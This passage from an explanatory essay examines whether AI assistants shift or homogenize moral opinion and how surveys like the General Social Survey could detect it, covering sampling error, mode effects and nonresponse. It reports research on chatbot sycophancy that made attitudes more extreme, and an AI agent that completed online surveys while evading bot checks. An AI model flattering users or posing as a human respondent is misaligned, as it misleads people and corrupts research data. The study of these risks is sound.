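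They tested retrodiction by hiding real answers from the model and comparing its estimates with other organisations' polls from the missing years. The model performed strongly on both tests. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual national percentages. It also reported that, given one person who agreed and one who disagreed, the model assigned the first a higher probability of agreeing 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions never included in the survey, the two figures were 0.67 and 73%, which the paper calls modest.

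The correlation of 0.98 comes mostly from large differences between questions. Almost everyone agrees with some statements and almost no one with others, and a model can predict those differences while missing small changes in the answers to any one question. If the true percentages had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, a correlation of 0.98 would still leave a typical error of about 5 points, and the whole fall in Gallup's series was 7 points. Predictions with that much error are good enough to locate the decades-long rise in support for same-sex marriage, one of the uses Kim and Lee propose, but too coarse to detect an effect of AI that may amount to a point or two.

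The estimates also risk circularity. The survey answers in the training data all predate ChatGPT, but the language model that interprets the questions learned from internet text that over-represents some groups and, as Kim and Lee note, recent years. If it associates two opinions more closely than Americans did in 1990, some of that association could enter the estimates for 1990. Chatbots learned from similar text, and if they draw people towards the same associations, later answers will differ less from the estimated baseline than from a real one, and the analyst will underestimate the change.

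Homogenization is even harder to detect this way. Kim and Lee cite several studies in which language models gave a much narrower range of answers than real respondents, especially within a group such as Republicans. They designed their model to reduce this narrowing by learning about each respondent separately, and tested whether it does. Any narrowing that remained would make the past look too uniform, so real answers from 2026 could seem as varied as the baseline even if people had become more alike. The model also reduces every answer to agree or disagree, which would hide a move from "strongly agree" to "agree", even though convergence on the middle would take that form in many questions.

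Predicted answers can still help in planning a survey. Kim and Lee suggest that organisations could leave out questions whose answers a model predicts well and spend the time on others. A survey meant to detect AI's influence should probably keep some of the predictable questions, because it would be useful to know if the answers stopped following from people's other opinions.

### What a usable record needs

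To serve as a baseline, an archive must first provide the exact wording of its questions and answer options. NORC tells researchers to look these up in its codebook because the short labels in the data file give only a general idea. For example, the label for the abortion question doesn't mention legality, so a reader could think the question is about whether abortion is right rather than whether it should be legal. NORC also renamed the variable for same-sex marriage from MARHOMO to MARSAME in the 2024 release, so a program written for the old name would not find it.

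Each answer needs a date, exact to the day where possible, because "2022" covers both May and mid-December, after ChatGPT's release. Each answer also needs a note of whether the person gave it to an interviewer or typed it, because people may answer differently in the two settings and someone alone at a computer can consult a chatbot.

*Weights* are numbers that make some respondents count for more than others, so that the sample matches the population. NORC recommends one set for most analyses because it covers 1972 to 2024, while another set, with a further adjustment for people who did not respond, starts only in 2004. Switching from one set to the other partway through a series could make opinion appear to change slightly when it had not. Using the separate 2024 file with the combined file for earlier years could cause a similar error, because the 2024 file includes an extra 677 Hispanic,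 Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents from NORC's online panel, whom the combined file leaves out.

For free-text answers, the archive should keep the original words, including spelling mistakes. Tidying a transcript may remove the variety a researcher is looking for, particularly if an AI tool does it.

Publishing participants' answers in their own words also makes consent more difficult. NORC promises participants that it will publish their answers only in combination with other people's and never identify them, but a paragraph about somebody's own abortion could identify its writer. For 2024, NORC made several public variables coarser, including region and field of study, and moved others to restricted files available only by application. Such details would help researchers compare groups heavily exposed to AI with others. New surveys could ask people for permission to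 reuse their text, say whether that includes processing by language models, and offer controlled access where publication is too risky. Researchers using old free-text archives are limited to what participants agreed to at the time.

The last requirement is proof that nobody has altered the record, although honest corrections are common. NORC has corrected a response label on the trust question in several years of data, and it had to repeat a correction to a 2012 variable because one release left it out. It logs such changes and numbers its releases, so a study should state which release it used. Researchers can also compare NORC's files with copies at the University of California, the Roper Center and the Inter-University Consortium for Political and Social Research.

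A *cryptographic hash* would make the comparison exact. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If an archive publishes the hash on a known date, anyone can later check that their copy is the same file. For free text, the date matters as much as the match. A collection of essays whose hash was public before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 cannot contain anything written with ChatGPT, but a collection assembled in 2026 from undated files might.

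## How large an AI effect must be before a survey can see it

Even a carefully kept archive can't reveal a change in opinion smaller than the error in its averages. Each round of a repeated cross-sectional survey samples different people, so the average answer varies a little between rounds even if nobody has changed their mind. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how strong AI's influence would have to be to stand out from this variation, but it isn't an estimate for any country.

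### A model of the pull

Suppose a person's answer to a question is *y*, and an assistant favours the position *m*. Using the assistant moves the person a fraction *k* of the way towards *m*, so their new answer is (1 − *k*)*y* + *km*. If *k* is 0.1 and the assistant's position is 4, someone who used to answer 2 now answers 2.2. A share *p* of the population uses the assistant, and users started with the same mix of opinions as everyone else. Before the assistant arrived, the average answer was *M* and the variance was *V*. Afterwards:

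new average = *M* + *pk*(*m* − *M*)

new variance = *V*[1 − *p*(1 − (1 − *k*)²)] + *p*(1 − *p*)*k*²(*m* − *M*)²

In the first formula, *m* − *M* is the distance from the average opinion to the assistant's position. Users move a fraction *k* of that distance, and multiplying by *p* accounts for the people who don't move.

The variance formula has two parts because the assistant has two opposite effects on the spread of answers. All users move towards the same point, which multiplies the distance between any two of them by (1 − *k*) and the variance among them by (1 − *k*)². The variance among non-users stays at *V*. The first part of the formula is the average of these two variances, weighted by group size. The second part adds variance because the users' average has moved away from the non-users' average by *k*(*m* − *M*). This part is zero if nobody or everybody uses the assistant.

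Suppose the average answer is 3, the variance is 1, the assistant's answer is 4, the pull is 0.1 and half the population uses the assistant. The average rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. The average variance within the two groups, users and non-users, is 0.905, and the variance between them is 0.0025, so the new variance is 0.9075. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.953, so AI has caused some homogenization as well as a shift.

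### What sampling error hides

Suppose 2,000 people answer the question in each round, slightly fewer than the number of people NORC would have asked a rotating question in 2024. In a simple random sample, the standard error of each average (the typical distance between the sample's average and the population's) would be 1/√2,000 of a standard deviation, or 0.022.

Real surveys are less precise. NORC saves money by interviewing several people in the same area. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so a second interview on the same street adds less information than one in another state. Weighting also reduces precision. The *design effect* is the factor by which these features increase the variance of an estimate. Pew Research Center's *2022 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2022) gives a common approximation for an entire survey: 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their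 standard deviation divided by their average). If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 1.5, the result is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25.

NORC's *Sampling Design & Weighting* treats 1,500 interviews from the early General Social Survey as equivalent to about 1,000 from a simple random sample, a design effect of 1.5. Stanford University's *General Social Surveys (GSS)* puts the design effect between 1.5 and 1.8. At 1.5, 2,000 answers per round are equivalent to about 1,333 from a simple random sample, so the standard error of the difference between two rounds is √(2/1,333), or about 0.039 standard deviations.

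Analysts usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true shift of that size would be significant only about half the time, because half the estimates would fall below it. To have an 80% chance of being significant, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The standard error of the difference between two rounds is 0.039 standard deviations, so the smallest shift with an 80% chance of being significant is 2.8 × 0.039, or about 0.11 standard deviations.

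The shift of 0.05 in the example is less than half that size, and comparing one question across two rounds would detect it about one time in four. The fall of 0.047 in the standard deviation is somewhat easier to detect. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve and the same design effect applies, the difference between two standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.027, so the fall would be statistically significant about four times in ten.

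A design effect of 1.5 may also be too optimistic for recent rounds. Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026), in *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*, estimated that the 592 Black respondents in the main 2024 sample typically gave only as much precision as a simple random sample of 179, and the 465 Hispanic respondents only as much as one of 171. These figures imply design effects of about 3. The design effect for the whole sample may differ, but if it were 3, the smallest reliably detectable shift would rise to 0.15. Pedlow (2013), in *Calculating Design-Corrected Standard Errors for the General Social Survey, 1975-2012*, warns that software assumes a simple random sample unless the analyst supplies the survey's design variables. An analyst who left them out would report too small a standard error and might mistake sampling variation for an effect of AI.

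### From a laboratory effect to a national one

The experiments with writing assistants found effects of about 0.2 standard deviations on the opinions people gave shortly after writing. About half of American adults use chatbots, so the national average would move by at most 0.1 if every user were affected as much as those participants. Effects also fade with time. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so it is reasonable to assume that a third remains when a survey reaches people some weeks later. That leaves a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations.

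Two rounds with 2,000 answers each would detect such a shift about one time in seven. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 21,000 answers per round. If only 14% of the effect remained, as Hackenburg and colleagues found after about ten months, the shift would be 0.014 and the survey would need about 120,000 answers per round.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. A difference must be at least about 0.076 to be significant here, so any study that detected a true shift of 0.03 would report it as more than twice its real size. If many researchers each test a different question and publish only their significant results, readers will think AI has much more influence than it does.

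The laboratory effect is even less informative about homogenization, because it gives only the product of *k* and the distance to the assistant's position. An average shift of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that users moved a fifth of the way to a position one standard deviation away, or a tenth of the way to a position two standard deviations away. If half the population used the assistant, the standard deviation would fall by about 9% in the first case and 4% in the second, before any of the effect faded. It wouldn't fall among users who all moved by the same amount in the same direction. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to report how far people moved from different starting points as well as the average effect.

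### Designs that can detect smaller shifts

Before recruiting 21,000 respondents, researchers can get more out of existing surveys by using more questions, more rounds or a panel. The first two rows of the table repeat the results above, and the other rows give the results with these options. Every row assumes 2,000 respondents per round who answer every question.

| Design | Design effect | Standard error of the change | Smallest shift found 80% of the time |
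|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one round before and one after | 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| The same | 3 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Average of ten questions, one round before and one after | 1.5 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| One question, three rounds before and three after | 1.5 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| One question, the same people before and after | 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.059 |
| Average of ten questions, three rounds before and three after | 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

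Averaging ten questions helps because much of the variation in people's answers is specific to one question and partly cancels out. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.2 between answers to any two questions. Adding more questions helps little, because the variation that the answers share never cancels. Even a thousand questions would lower the detectable shift only to about 0.05.

Pooling also works only if assistants lean the same way on all the questions. If they pushed answers in one direction on seven questions and in the other on three, the average would move only 40% as much. A chatbot that leans left on taxes may not lean left on everything else. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, cite earlier research in which left-leaning models expressed conservative opinions on religion. The safest approach is to record how the assistants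 answer each survey question and fix the direction of every item before looking at the survey results. Otherwise an analyst could choose the directions that make the pooled shift look largest.

More rounds reduce sampling error, but the General Social Survey won't have three rounds entirely after ChatGPT's release until 2028. Extra rounds also help less than the table suggests, because things other than AI move opinion between rounds within each period, and the table's figures don't account for that movement.

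A panel can detect smaller shifts because it compares each person with their own earlier answer, which removes stable differences between people, such as some being consistently more liberal than the rest of their group. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the detectable shift would be 0.077 instead of 0.059. Panels lose this advantage if many members drop out or if people mostly make up their answers on the spot.

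The combination in the last row would just about detect the shift of 0.03. This case is optimistic, but it shows that detection is possible, though difficult.

### Repetition and indirect influence

The estimate of 0.03 assumes that each user was influenced only once. Suppose each conversation moves a person a tenth of the way from their current position to the assistant's, and 40% of any shift remains after a month. A month after a single conversation, the person is 4% of the way there. With a conversation every month, the figure just before each new conversation eventually levels off at about 6%, only about two percentage points higher.

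Daily use gives a very different result. If the fading is spread evenly over the month, about 97% of a shift remains after one day. If each day's use moved a person just 1% of the way towards the assistant's position, the shifts would build up until the person was about 24% of the way there. If half the population used such an assistant, and its position was one standard deviation from the national average, that average would move by 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers could probably detect that with two rounds of a survey.

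However, people are unlikely to react to the hundredth version of an argument as they did to the first, and most don't discuss the same moral question every day. The calculation therefore shows how much depends on whether effects add up. *Talk2AI* (2026) may help researchers check whether later conversations have as much effect as the first. The dataset covers four waves of persuasive conversations with AI, held with 770 people chosen to represent Italian adults, and records how persuasive each session was.

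Jakesch and colleagues point out that users can also pass an assistant's influence on to the people who read what they write. If each one-point shift in average opinion led to another 0.2 points through what people read and heard from each other, then a further 0.04, and so on, the total would approach 1.25 times the direct effect. A direct shift of 0.033 would become 0.042. That is still hard to detect, so indirect influence would have to be much stronger to make a visible difference by itself.

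### Assistants that agree with their users

In the model, the assistant has one position for everybody, but chatbots tend to adapt to the person they are talking to, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Nehring and colleagues gave five older chatbots 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets, and on average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. More recently, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* tested 11 AI models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

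An assistant that repeated each user's opinion would have no effect in the model, because users would already hold the position it argued for. It widens the spread only if it argues for something more extreme than the user believes. Suppose it takes a position twice as far from the average as the user's own. With an average of 3, it argues for 5 with someone who answers 4, and for 1 with someone who answers 2. If both move a tenth of the way, their answers become 4.1 and 1.9. The variance among users rises by 21%. If half the population uses the assistant, the overall standard deviation rises by about 5%, while the average stays the same. The assistant in the first example narrowed the spread by almost the same amount, so if half the users had each kind, the spread would hardly change.

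Real chatbots probably do less to widen the spread than their agreeable manner suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting share prices or rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or discussed the task with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

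The chatbots were sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet the conversations brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. The choices probably converged because the other 38% of considerations included points people had not thought of. Accuracy improved in tasks with a correct answer, which fits this explanation.

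In a third condition, Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to help participants feel confident about their leaning. This eliminated most or all of the convergence, but it did not leave the two sides significantly further apart than they were among people who decided alone. Sycophancy therefore matters, though ordinary chatbots may not be sycophantic enough for it to outweigh the information they provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their standard chatbot with 54 other models and found that its sycophancy was typical, with no clear upward trend in newer models.

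The results may not carry over to moral opinions. Most of the tasks involved money, and someone may accept new information about a lottery more readily than about abortion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 participants. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the research, standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Opinions could therefore spread further apart if companies make chatbots much more agreeable, or if people seek out agreeable ones. For today's standard chatbots, the experiments give more reason to expect slight convergence or no change than a wider spread.

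### Where the model is too simple

Because a survey's answer scale has ends, the spread of answers depends partly on their average. On a yes-or-no question, a rise from 80% to 85% "yes" reduces the standard deviation by about 11%, even if the AI assistant pushed everybody by the same amount. A similar effect occurs on a five-point scale when most answers are already close to one end. Researchers looking for homogenization should therefore prefer questions whose average is near the middle, or check whether the spread fell by more than the shift alone would produce.

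Answers also contain random error, because people misread a question or hesitate between 3 and 4 and pick one. An assistant that draws opinions together does not reduce this error. If random error accounts for 40% of the variance in the first example, the standard deviation falls by about 3% instead of 5%, and the chance of detecting the fall drops from about four in ten to one in six. The error does not change the size of the shift in the average.

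The model also assumes that users start with the same opinions as everyone else, which is unlikely because younger people use AI far more. If users already averaged 3.5 in the first example, they would be only half as far from the assistant's position, and the national average would rise by 0.025 instead of 0.05.

### What finding no change would mean

If a researcher compares one question in two rounds and finds the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.08 to +0.08 standard deviations. Provided opinion would not have changed without AI, this is good evidence against the larger possible effects, such as the full laboratory effect of 0.2 lasting among half the population, or daily use moving the average by 0.12. An unchanged standard deviation would likewise count against half the population having moved a fifth of the way towards one position.

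Finding no change would be compatible with the shift of 0.03 that remains after allowing for exposure and fading, or with a large effect on a small group, since a shift of 0.3 among a tenth of the population moves the average by 0.03. It would also not rule out assistants pushing different groups in opposite directions, or an AI effect cancelled by some other change in opinion. With ten well-chosen questions and three rounds on each side, the confidence interval would narrow to about ±0.023. Finding no change would then be evidence against even a shift of 0.03, provided that assistants had leaned the same way on all ten questions.

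## Changes in the numbers that are not changes in opinion

AI may move the average answer to a survey question by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A change in survey method can easily move it further, and the General Social Survey changed its methods in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For example, Americans' trust in one another after 2018 held steady, fell by eight points or nearly halved, depending on which respondents an analyst looks at.

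*The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for this question and two others. In the table, "interviews" means interviews conducted in person or by phone, and the web columns combine data from 2021 and 2022.

| Answer | Interviews, 2018 | Interviews, 2022 | Web, no extra option | Web, extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 33.9% | 26.2% | 34.5% | 17.6% |
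| Marijuana should be legal | 59.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 61.7% |
| The Bible is the word of God | 29.2% | 29.9% | 22.1% | 20.4% |

The extra option was "it depends" for trust, "no opinion" for marijuana and "something else" for the Bible. Interviewers have always recorded such answers when people volunteer them, but don't read them out as options. A web questionnaire must either display the option or omit it, so NORC displayed it to a random half of web respondents. Because the split was random, a change of opinion can't explain the gap between 34.5% and 17.6%.

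### Answering an interviewer and answering a screen

A *mode effect* is a difference in answers that comes from how people take a survey, for example online instead of face to face. In 2018 nearly everyone answered the General Social Survey in person. In 2021, 88% answered online, and in 2022, when NORC brought back in-person interviews, 46% answered online.

*The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects* (Hope, Campanelli and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea that an interviewer motivates people to answer accurately and makes the task easier, but reduces their privacy. Someone who thinks an affair is sometimes excusable may not want to say so to an interviewer. They have less reason to hide this view in an online survey, but no one is there to explain the question or notice if they click through without reading.

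The presence of a live interviewer seems to affect answers more than being in the same room does. *A randomized experiment evaluating survey mode effects for video interviewing* reports that video interviews resembled in-person interviews more than online questionnaires did, on several measures of careless answering and of answering to look good. The video interviews in the 2020 American National Election Studies are therefore probably closer to the older in-person interviews than to the web responses from the same year.

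People may also answer differently when they read a list of answers than when they hear it. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* describes several questions about government spending on which web respondents more often chose one end of the scale. This can change the spread of answers as well as the average. If answers on a three-point scale went from 30%, 40% and 30% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the standard deviation would rise by 7%. That would more than offset the 5% fall in the earlier example, in which half the population used the same assistant.

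NORC examined 163 questions, adjusting for respondents' characteristics, such as age and education, and for whether it had first offered them an interview or the web questionnaire. It sorted the main moral questions as follows.

| NORC's assessment | Questions |
|---|---|
| Likely to be sensitive to mode | Extramarital sex; whether a racist may speak in the community |
| Needs further investigation | Abortion for any reason, because of poverty or after rape; suicide by someone with an incurable disease |
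| Less likely to be sensitive | Same-sex relations; premarital sex; the death penalty; abortion in the other four circumstances |

Party affiliation is also likely to be sensitive to whether people answer on the web or to an interviewer, because web respondents were more often classified as independents who lean towards neither party. Some of them might have told an interviewer that they leaned towards one. If so, the web respondents who count as Republicans or Democrats are firmer partisans, and the gap between the parties will look wider even though nobody's opinion has changed.

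Embarrassment doesn't explain all of these differences. Web respondents also reported higher rates of voting, although people should be more likely to exaggerate how often they vote when speaking to an interviewer. Perhaps keen voters are more willing to fill in a web questionnaire. NORC warns that its comparisons do not isolate the effect of the mode itself, because who answers in each mode depends partly on which modes NORC offered, when, and with what incentives.

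### Running two methods side by side

The surest way to separate a change of method from a change of opinion is to use the old and new methods at the same time. NORC did this for the General Social Survey in 1975 and 1976, using quota sampling for half the sample and fully random selection for the other half. As the survey's sampling appendix explains, if the share of "very happy" people rose by 10 percent, researchers could check whether the new sampling method was responsible. NORC split the sample again in 1983 and 1993, when it updated the list of areas from which it draws households. In 2021 the pandemic made in-person interviews unsafe, so there was no parallel in-person sample to show how much of the change since 2018 came from the new method.

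The 2022 experiment, which offered some households an interview first and others a web survey first, filled part of this gap. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports that NORC then offered the other mode to people who had not responded, but approached only about a fifth of the nonrespondents in the web-first group.

Among people who answered in the first mode offered, 30% of the answer percentages differed significantly between the experiment's two groups. When people who answered in the follow-up mode were added, under 4% did, which is about what chance would produce. This result supports comparing 2022 with 2024, when NORC repeated the design. It gives less support for comparing 2018 with 2022, because both groups included web respondents and neither reproduced the 2018 method.

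A mode effect distorts a comparison between survey rounds more when the share of web respondents changes more. Suppose people answer a question 0.1 standard deviations higher online than in person. Going from almost no web respondents in 2018 to 46% in 2022 would raise the average by about 0.046 standard deviations, more than the 0.03 that AI might plausibly cause. If the web share changed by five percentage points between two later rounds, the average would move by only 0.005.

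Another check is to drop the web respondents and compare only interviews across years. NORC advises against analysing one mode alone, because it designed the survey for use as a whole and its weights don't make each mode's respondents representative. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* supplies weights that match each mode's respondents to the national population on the main demographic characteristics. With these weights, interview answers were closer than web answers to those from 2016–2018 on 70% of 143 attitude questions.

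This suggests that the web questionnaire contributed to the break in the trend, but it doesn't prove that the interviews are more accurate. Where opinion did change after 2018, the answers furthest from the earlier results may be the most accurate. Analysts who use this check also need a recent release of the data, because NORC has reclassified 237 respondents from 2021 and 2022 as having used more than one mode.

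Comparing people by the mode NORC offered them first is safer, because NORC assigned it at random. The General Social Survey's *modesequence* variable records this mode for 1,540 interview-first and 2,004 web-first respondents in 2022, and for 1,511 interview-first and 1,798 web-first respondents in 2024. If opinion shifted between those rounds, the shift should appear in both groups, allowing for sampling error.

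Researchers can also choose questions that NORC considers less sensitive to mode, such as the one on same-sex relations, which has recently shown a fall in acceptance. However, NORC required strong statistical evidence before calling a question likely to be sensitive. With about 1,600 people in each mode, it would usually miss a gap of 0.05 standard deviations between modes. A question that NORC considers less sensitive could therefore still have an error as large as AI's probable effect.

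A change of survey mode can also distort results from panels. *The impact of mixing survey modes on estimates of change* (2022) compared in-person interviews with a mixture of web and in-person responses across 41 variables. Estimates of how much individuals changed did not differ. But for most variables, the design affected the correlation between people's starting points and their later change. A negative correlation indicates convergence, because it means that people with high scores tend to come down and people with low scores tend to go up. A change of mode could therefore make a panel's members appear to homogenize, or hide real homogenization, even if it did not alter the average change.

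### People who no longer answer

| Round | Response rate | Main way of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 to 1998 | Usually 75–79% | In person |
| 2000 to 2012 | 70–71% | In person |
| 2014 | 69.2% | In person |
| 2016 | 61.3% | In person |
| 2018 | 59.5% | In person |
| 2021 | 17% | Web |
| 2022 | 50.5% | In person and web |
| 2024 | 44.6% | In person and web |

In *Response Rates and Representativeness*, Morgan (2020) examined whether the decline in response rates up to 2018 had made the sample less like the country. Morgan compared the sample's demographics with those of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is far larger and which people must answer by law, and found no apparent decline in the match yet.

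That is reassuring about age, sex, race and education, and weighting can correct moderate mismatches in such characteristics. But weighting assumes, for example, that the people without a degree who responded think like those who didn't respond, and a census survey can't test that because it doesn't collect opinions.

The assumption failed in 2021, when the survey seemed to show that religion had collapsed during the pandemic. Schnabel (2024) attributes the apparent decline to people who did not take part. Among the survey's panel members, 36% of those who declined to participate took the Bible literally, compared with 25% of those who answered online. Similarly, in the first table in this section, the share calling the Bible the word of God was almost the same in interviews in 2018 and 2022 but about seven points lower on the web.

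A simple calculation can show whether nonresponse could plausibly explain a particular change. Suppose the people who respond in a later round are the same kind of people as before, minus some who have stopped responding. Between 2018 and 2021 the response rate fell from 59.5% to 17%, so about 71% of the kind of people who responded in 2018 were missing in 2021. Their absence would change a percentage by three points if they differed from the remaining respondents by only about four points. Between 2022 and 2024 about 12% went missing, so the same change would require a difference of about 26 points. Nonresponse could easily have produced a small change in 2021, but it is a less likely explanation for one between 2022 and 2024.

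Repeated attempts to reach people also help. In the 2022 experiment, NORC offered some people the web questionnaire first and others an interview first. Initially, respondents in the web-first group were more often white, married and college-educated than those in the interview-first group. After the follow-up, these differences shrank to about two percentage points or less. Researchers can similarly compare early respondents with those who responded only after a follow-up. If the late respondents have different opinions, the people who never responded may differ even more.

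The separate 2024 file needs particular care. Wells and colleagues (2026) report that its extra respondents, from NORC's online panel, all answered on the web, and that their response rate was 3.5% after allowing for people who had refused to join the panel or had left it. Many of these respondents' answers differed from the main sample's in ways that fit earlier evidence of mode effects.

### Wording, order and "don't know"

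Even within one mode, small changes to a questionnaire can change the results. Researchers can check for this by showing each version to a random half of respondents in the same round. NORC's *Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* describes how the General Social Survey does this. Within each of the three sets of questions, NORC randomly assigns people to form X or Y, so that half see the usual version and half see the experimental one.

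In 2021 and 2022, NORC used the forms to test whether web respondents answered differently when several abortion questions appeared together in a grid. The question about abortion for any reason appeared on its own screen for everyone, so only the layout of the earlier questions varied. In 2021, 60.1% of those who had seen the grids said yes, compared with 54.7% of the others. In 2022, the gap was 4.5 points in the same direction. Neither difference was significant after Sparkman and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. NORC reports that a separate experiment on the order of the answers to one question also found no effect.

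Earlier questions can also influence an answer by bringing a subject to mind. In 2024, NORC included questions from the American National Election Studies in the main questionnaire for the first time. An analyst who finds that the parties have moved apart on a moral question since 2022 should check whether people answered these political questions first. If they did, some may have been thinking about their party more than respondents in 2022 were.

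Changes in who answers "don't know" are harder to spot because analysts often drop those people before calculating a percentage. Dropping them works well for marijuana, where 75% of web respondents who gave an opinion supported legalisation whether or not they had seen the "no opinion" option. The same calculation gives 63% for 2018 and 72% for interviews in 2022, so support probably rose.

The same fix, dropping people who answered "it depends", does not work for the question about trust. Among the remaining web respondents, 35% of those who had not seen the option trusted most people, compared with 28% of those who had. The option must have drawn a larger share of trusting people than of wary people, so dropping those who chose it makes Americans look less trusting than they are.

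NORC also found that web respondents often leave fewer questions unanswered, including the one on the death penalty. Its assessment of mode sensitivity ignored missing answers, so a question can pass that test even if the web questionnaire led undecided people to choose a side. A careful analyst would calculate the result three ways, with "don't know" excluded, counted as a separate answer, and placed in the middle of the scale if there is one. If the direction of the change depends on how "don't know" is treated, it isn't safe to call it a change of opinion.

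### When AI answers the survey

All of these errors existed before chatbots. A newer one is that some answers may come from AI. Thirty-four percent of online participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had used AI for written answers.

AI-written survey answers can make people's writing look more alike even if nobody's unaided writing has changed. In the drone survey discussed earlier, pairs of human answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.347 and pairs of AI answers 0.535. Suppose 34% of answers are now AI-written and a human answer is no more similar to an AI answer than to another human answer. Both answers would then be AI-written in about 12% of pairs, which would raise the average similarity to about 0.37. The true effect may be smaller, since people who have used AI for survey answers don't necessarily use it for all of them.

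Fully automated respondents could do the same to multiple-choice answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. 404 Media (2025) reports that it evaded detection 99.8% of the time. According to the abstract, quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), the checks it passed included following instructions, solving logic puzzles and answering "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose a machine, for instance by asking for something most people can't do.

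Suppose real opinion averages 3 on a five-point scale with a variance of 1, and one response in ten comes from a language model whose answers average 3.5 with a variance of 0.2. The survey's average rises to 3.05 and its standard deviation falls to 0.97. In the earlier model, the same shift required half the population to move a tenth of the way towards an assistant. But automated answers don't always narrow the spread. Someone running many agents could give each one different opinions, and random clicking would scatter the answers.

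Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can get through, but it did not measure how many already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this work overstates its case and conflates different risks. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found they were not yet doing so. Two of that study's authors also work for Prolific, but an outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called it rigorous. She thought organised human fraud, sometimes with the help of language models, was part of a broader problem.

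The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence of such fraud. The researcher Litman found people trading advice on how to get into paid surveys, and buying and selling worker accounts. Much of what had looked like bots was people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money. The same people could write fluent answers with a language model, so past estimates of how many bad responses were automated are of little use for predicting how many will be.

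The General Social Survey is much less open to mass fraud because nobody can volunteer for it. NORC draws addresses at random and selects one adult in each household, and nobody else there may take that person's place. Interviewers also make it hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed, because respondents have to answer aloud. Web respondents from the same sample can still do so, and they have a reason to take shortcuts, since the median interview in 2018 lasted two hours. Any error from chatbot use wouldn't cancel out when later rounds are compared with the 2022 baseline, because fieldwork for that round was nearly over when ChatGPT came out.

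Checks inside the questionnaire still catch careless people, but passing them is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. It works better to control who can enter the survey by inviting known addresses and confirming that the selected person is answering. Researchers can also record whether free-text answers were typed or pasted, although an AI agent can type and a person can retype a chatbot's answer. NORC's technical file for 2024 gives each web respondent's device, operating system and browser, which could help reveal unusual groups of responses but wouldn't expose someone who consulted a chatbot on another device.

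The most useful test is whether a change also appears among people who spoke to an interviewer. Comparing NORC's two randomly assigned groups is fairer but less powerful. In 2022, 60% of the web-first group and 28% of the interview-first group answered online. If those shares stayed the same and one in ten web responses were contaminated, 6% of all responses in the web-first group and 2.8% in the interview-first group would be contaminated. If each contaminated response were half a standard deviation too high, the groups' averages would differ by 0.016 standard deviations, far too little to detect.

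### A checklist before calling it a change of opinion

An analyst who finds a difference between an archived round and a later one should be able to confirm all of the following:

1. The wording, the answer options on display and the preceding questions are the same in both rounds, or a randomised comparison has shown that the differences don't matter.
2. The change is larger than sampling error, calculated with the survey's design variables and with comparable weights in both rounds.
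3. The share of people answering online is about the same in both rounds. If it isn't, the change is clearly larger than the new mix of modes could produce.
4. The change appears among both interviewed and web respondents and, for 2022 and later, in both of the groups to which NORC assigned people at random.
5. The people who stopped responding would have to hold implausibly different opinions to account for the change.
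6. The direction of the change stays the same however the analyst treats "don't know" and "it depends".
7. Any fall in the spread of answers, or any rise in the similarity of texts, also appears where respondents could not have used AI to answer.
8. Another organisation's survey, with a different sample and method, shows a change in the same direction.

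## How moral opinion changes without AI

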